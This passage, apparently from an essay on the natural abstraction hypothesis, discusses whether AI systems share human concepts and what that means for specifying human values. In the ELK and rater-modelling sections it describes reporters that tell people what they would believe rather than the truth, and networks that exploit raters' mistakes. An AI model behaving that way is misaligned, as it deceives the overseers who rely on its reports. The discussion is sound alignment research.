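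The symbolic networks were given variables with human names, yet they behaved less like people than networks that had to work from pixels. A human concept of a chair includes a sense of which other things resemble chairs, which the label "chair" leaves out. A search for human abstractions inside a model could also miss these resemblances if it checked only whether some variable tracks the label.

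### Learning from data that people made

Most of the models in these comparisons learned from human material, which could explain much of the agreement. A language model may group robins with sparrows because writers do. Kutlu acknowledges that his corrected score measures agreement with the captions people would write for a scene, rather than with the scene itself. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect the broad agreement they found, because the models' internet data overlaps. Huh and colleagues cite work by Conwell and colleagues showing that training data strongly affects how well networks match brain activity.

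Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their disagreement about a word shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the word's frequency, as the error of an average does when the sample grows. This fits the idea that the models are estimating the same thing. But the pattern would look the same whether that thing was a fact about the world or a habit of human writers.

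Vision models that learn without text, such as DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels or captions, give better evidence. A language model's categories come from human writing, so comparing DINOv2 with one indirectly compares it with people. The two models broadly agree, which suggests that photographs alone contain much of the structure that people put into words. Bai and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the vision model that led to the most human-like choices was DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that also learned mainly from images without text.

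A learner trained without labels could still pick up the boundaries of "dog" from the photographs people chose to take and collect. A picture of a dog usually shows the whole dog near the middle, and rarely just its back half with a patch of carpet. DINOv2's developers also selected many of its training images for their resemblance to existing research collections, which people had assembled around named categories.

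Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, removed some of this influence by training pairs of JEPAs without text or any contact between the two networks, each on its own view of the same scenes. Their data included photographs of toys from many angles and street scenes filmed from cars. A single matrix then translated one network's representations into the other's to a good approximation, even when the two views shared almost no pixels. After this translation, a classifier trained on one network worked on the other with no further training. For one common type of network, the matrix has about 147,000 entries, less than 1% of the size of the network. The theorem on natural latents doesn't guarantee a translation this short.

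But the two networks had the same training method, so the result doesn't show that different kinds of learner would agree. The method also doesn't penalise mixing the components of a representation. If a network's representation is multiplied by any invertible matrix and its predictor is adjusted to match, its predictions are as good as before. Zhang and colleagues' translation between networks also doesn't show whether people would recognise what either network has learned.

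A stronger test would train several kinds of network on recordings that nobody had framed or selected, such as months of footage from fixed cameras in a forest, and train a comparison group on the same amount of ordinary web photographs. People who had never seen the networks' output would judge which clips were alike. If the forest networks grouped trees, birds and deer about as people do, human selection of the data couldn't be the reason. If they grouped clips mainly by light and movement, much of the agreement in current models would probably come from the choices of photographers and writers. The forest footage would have to be varied enough for a fair comparison, since a network that has seen only three deer may fail to group them for lack of examples.

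Even that experiment would leave out learning about objects by handling them, as people do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether models that predict the effects of actions converge. Footage without people could also never test concepts such as money or a promise, because money and promises exist only where people do.

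## Would shared abstractions make human values easier to specify?

Anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values has to express them in terms of something the system represents. If its model of the world already contains variables for friends, forests and promises, a short instruction might be enough to refer to them. Otherwise, someone would have to define friendship in terms of whatever variables the model does contain.

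### Caring about things nobody observes

Wentworth concludes in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world, and on what those variables really are rather than on anyone's estimate of them. For example, a woman might hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Her hope is about the friend's actual life rather than what she herself will see or believe, because she may never find out what happened, and a comforting lie wouldn't make the hope come true.

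An AI system could help a person by using that person's model of the world, but the model may predict badly and may contain things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The system could instead use its own, better model, but the variables the person cares about may not be defined there. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a person's latent variable, and to say what "corresponds" means. If the variable is a natural latent, it is a function of the system's own latents, though that function may be very long.

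Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures, where some of the worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but they usually don't, so the system may learn that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Observing people's behavior has a different limitation. Most people care whether distant strangers are happy, but their choices rarely affect those strangers and so reveal little about how much they care.

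### Alignment by default

Wentworth's hopeful case, in *Alignment By Default*, is that ordinary training might solve the pointers problem without anyone planning it:

1. A network learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled data.
2. It can't simulate the physics, so it uses natural abstractions, including "person".
3. What people value is part of what it stores about them, much as a branching pattern is part of what it stores about a tree. A short function can therefore read human values from its activity.
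4. Developers then train it on a modest amount of data about what people want. The easiest way to fit this data is to use the concept it already has.

Wentworth gave the first three steps a 70% chance of succeeding and, if they do, the fourth a 10–20% chance. Wentworth estimated the chance for the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth later raised the 70% to at least 85%, but only for the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and was less sure that values themselves are.

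The fourth step is the weakest because labels record what raters approved of, which isn't always what people want. A network could fit the labels even better by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes the labels will be good enough for the network to pick out human values but too noisy for it to learn exactly how the raters go wrong, though it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

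A two-part code shows what the window depends on. Suppose a 100-bit instruction picks out the network's concept of what people want. Raters apply the same concept, but certain tricks fool them in 1% of cases, and a longer model of the raters predicts exactly when. Raters may also press the wrong button at random, and neither the concept nor the longer model predicts those errors.

| Random slips by raters | Extra bits to describe the raters | Labels needed before the model of the raters gives the shorter total |
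|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 124,000 |
| 20% of labels | 10,000 | 840,000 |
| 20% of labels | 10 | 840 |

Random slips widen the window because they make the raters' systematic mistakes harder to detect. With slips in 20% of labels, the concept of what people want starts to save bits after nearly 400 labels. If describing the raters takes 10,000 extra bits, that concept gives the shortest total until there are 840,000 labels. If it takes ten extra bits, the advantage ends at 840 labels. These sizes are guesses, and training doesn't minimise the total exactly. But a network trained on millions of reviews and arguments probably already has a good model of what people approve of, so describing the raters may take few extra bits.

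### Avoiding harm or sounding formal

A few examples can also pick out something much more superficial than the raters' approval. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 5, 20 or 40 examples of one user's choices between AI assistants. The user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Crowdworkers could tell the superficial features from the deeper values with about 90% accuracy.

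Across nine widely used models, with 12,000 questions for each, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised their scores somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so following the value half the time would not clearly be a mistake. The consistent preference for style is more informative, and is similar to how an image classifier may learn "green background" instead of "cow". Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the result with explicit instructions. These models can discuss harm and justice at length, so they probably had the relevant concepts but didn't infer them from the examples. This is some evidence against the last step of alignment by default, though examples in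 a prompt may work differently from labels in training.

### Translating the facts or predicting the rater

A network that has learned what raters approve of will do well until something fools the raters. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast people like best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for this trick to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone.

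The developers therefore train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The **direct translator** finds the predictor's information about the diamond and converts it into an answer.
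- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the truth. Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

A preference for short descriptions favours the direct translator, which answers honestly, over the human simulator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours, as they would be under the natural abstraction hypothesis. The translator needs a rule for each concept in the question, and these rules get longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from human ones. If the predictor tracked particles, for example, the rule for "diamond" might be enormous. The human simulator instead needs a model of how people reason, and the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. Even if the predictor's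 concepts are close to ours, a predictor trained on human writing may already contain a good model of human conclusions, which a human simulator could reuse with little added length.

Christiano and colleagues tried many other ways to favour the direct translator and found a possible failure for each.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Let the person who tampered with the camera write the answers | The reporter simulates a better-informed person, who would still miss tricks based on physics that nobody knows |
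| Penalise computing time, since the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is | The training questions may be so easy that simulating a person is cheap |
| Penalise the use of the forecast video, which the predictor computes last | The reporter says the diamond is safe as soon as it can tell that nobody will notice a theft |

The Alignment Research Center considered the penalty on computing time more promising than most ideas, because harder training questions might make it work. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could pass this test too, by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

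None of these failures was observed in an experiment. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure, so we can't infer from their analysis how often real training would produce a human simulator. The analysis does show that a reporter's good record on questions people can check is weak evidence that its other answers are correct.

### Five readings of a lost rook

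An honest reporter could tell us what a person did, but it is harder to establish what the person wanted, because people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a preference for short descriptions can separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

They assume that we already know a person's policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. A reward function R gives each action a score, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A reading of the person is any pair for which

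p(R) = π.

Suppose a chess player usually plays well but has just lost a rook by overlooking a threat. At least five interpretations of her behavior predict all her moves, including the one that lost the rook.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Plans well but sometimes overlooks threats |
| Perfectly rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the move with the highest score |
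| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the move with the lowest score |
| No preferences | Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever the scores are |
| Reversed | To lose | Plans as if she wanted the opposite, and sometimes overlooks threats |

The rational, anti-rational and no-preference readings are all about as short as any reading can be. Every reading produces the policy when we apply p to R, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy:

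K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c,

where c is a small constant. We can build each of these three readings by taking that shortest program and adding a few lines. For the perfectly rational reading, the extra lines give a score of 1 to whatever move the program outputs and 0 to every other move. If the program for her policy takes a million bits, the reading might take a million and fifty.

The ordinary reading can't be much shorter than that, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, people will pay more for goods just after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to specify how much of each price is due to bias. Even if the ordinary reading is the shortest, the reversed one only adds two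 minus signs to it.

Penalising running time doesn't help much either, because the no-preference reading takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The choice of reading matters in practice, because an assistant that adopted the reversed reading would help the player lose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that without assumptions about how people plan, every policy the assistant could follow risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

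### What would restore an answer

One objection is that the ordinary reading might be the shortest program for the behaviour. If a brain really contains goals and an imperfect planner, the shortest program may contain them too. The three extreme readings would then be slightly longer, since each adds something to that program, and even a few extra bits would greatly reduce their weight. A related objection is that the same construction works in physics. We could replace simple laws and a starting state with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

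This objection exposes a gap, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the ordinary reading is longer. But the objection works only if behaviour comes from a separate set of goals, and brains may not be organised so neatly. It also doesn't settle whether those goals are to be maximised or minimised. A programmer can write the same chess engine to maximise a score or to minimise a loss, and neither version is noticeably shorter. An assistant that mistook the loss for a score would conclude that the player wants the opposite of what they do want.

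Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add what they call normative assumptions, which say something about what people want or how they plan and can't come from observation alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action),

where β measures how reliably they choose the better option. This excludes the reversed reading because it makes better options more likely. Someone who picks fruit over crisps nine times out of ten then values the fruit more by ln 9/β, or about 2.2 if β is 1. But if she always overlooks the same kind of threat at chess, the formula implies that she likes losing rooks.

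We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging them by his confidence. If we could see that she called because she had judged from the cards that she would probably win, we would know she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards, which is the pointers problem again.

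People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes seeing preferences in someone's behaviour as a stance people take, even though it may not be the best way to predict that behaviour. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that values themselves have a structure that could let an AI system infer many of them from a few.

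A language model might pick up the shared assumptions from text, which is full of remarks such as "I forgot" and "she'll regret that". To predict these remarks, it has to learn what people count as a mistake. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so alignment by default could still work. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments about values and rationality differ between cultures and can change with the order in which questions are asked. Someone would still have to choose whose judgments the system should use, and under what conditions.

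### Would an AI system's concepts be alien?

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* explains his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is very pessimistic about alignment. Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky mostly rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a powerful system's nearest equivalent of "person" differed from ours, and a faithful translation were too long to find, a system with the goal of keeping people around might replace us with something that takes fewer resources and fits its own concept. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about the concepts at only 10–20%.

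Yudkowsky replied that an AI system might well have a concept of electrons that resembles ours, because it needs to predict the same natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and much less on concepts that depend on the thinker's own internal workings, such as "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) also depend heavily on the thinker's internal workings.

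A system doesn't have to share a concept to model it, however. One commenter argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a good predictor should represent their values fairly explicitly. Another thought a system could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy without finding the same things easy. This seems right for predictors that learn from a lot of human behaviour. For example, how easy ten-year-olds find a text affects their test scores, so a predictor could learn about it from those scores. The argument is weaker for situations no person has faced, because nothing in training checks whether the system extends the concept as people would.

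Yudkowsky suspects that more of their disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at a chosen concept, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about that, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either and has more hope for other methods. So even Wentworth, the more optimistic of the two, expects shared concepts to solve only part of the problem.

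An AI's concepts might not have to match human ones completely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that systems with alien motivations could still be reliable enough in practice, including in situations unlike their training. But it warns that relying on such motivations to stop smarter-than-human systems from seeking power is extremely dangerous.

### Trees, persons and fairness

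A concept probably carries over to an AI system better when its boundary depends less on values. The boundary of "tree" depends on them only a little. Grouping oaks with pines helps a learner predict shade, birdsong or falling branches, whatever its goals. Those goals may still affect the details, because a learner with limited memory keeps the distinctions that matter for its task. A timber company's system might separate species by price and ignore which ones children can climb. A gardener and a botanist may disagree about whether a banana plant is a tree, but very few human wishes depend on the answer.

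"Person" is just as easy in ordinary cases, because anything that predicts what will happen on a street needs to keep track of the people in it. But people care intensely about the difficult cases, such as embryos, patients in permanent comas and possible future copies of a mind on a computer. Two learners could agree on every physical fact about a patient and make the same forecasts, yet disagree about whether the patient is a person, and better prediction wouldn't settle the disagreement. It would matter far more once a powerful system could create such cases in large numbers.

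Fairness depends on values even in ordinary cases. Suppose Anna and Ben earn €100 together. Anna worked six hours and Ben worked four, but Ben is much poorer. They could split the money equally, give Anna €60 for her longer hours, or give Ben more because he needs it. All three rules are short, and a good predictor might store all three to forecast who will complain about each split. But the facts about the money and the work don't determine which rule is fair.

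A concept that depends on values is a problem for a predictor only when the values are those of whoever applies it. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, one reply listed "marriage", "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that don't depend on the thinker's internals, and "appealing" and "easy to understand" as concepts that do. Marriage exists only because people value certain commitments, but an observer who doesn't value them can still learn who is married. Similarly, a system can learn that Anna would call a €60 share fair and that Ben wouldn't. But if they ask it to divide the money fairly, it has to choose a rule, and it can't determine which one just by predicting their reactions, even perfectly.
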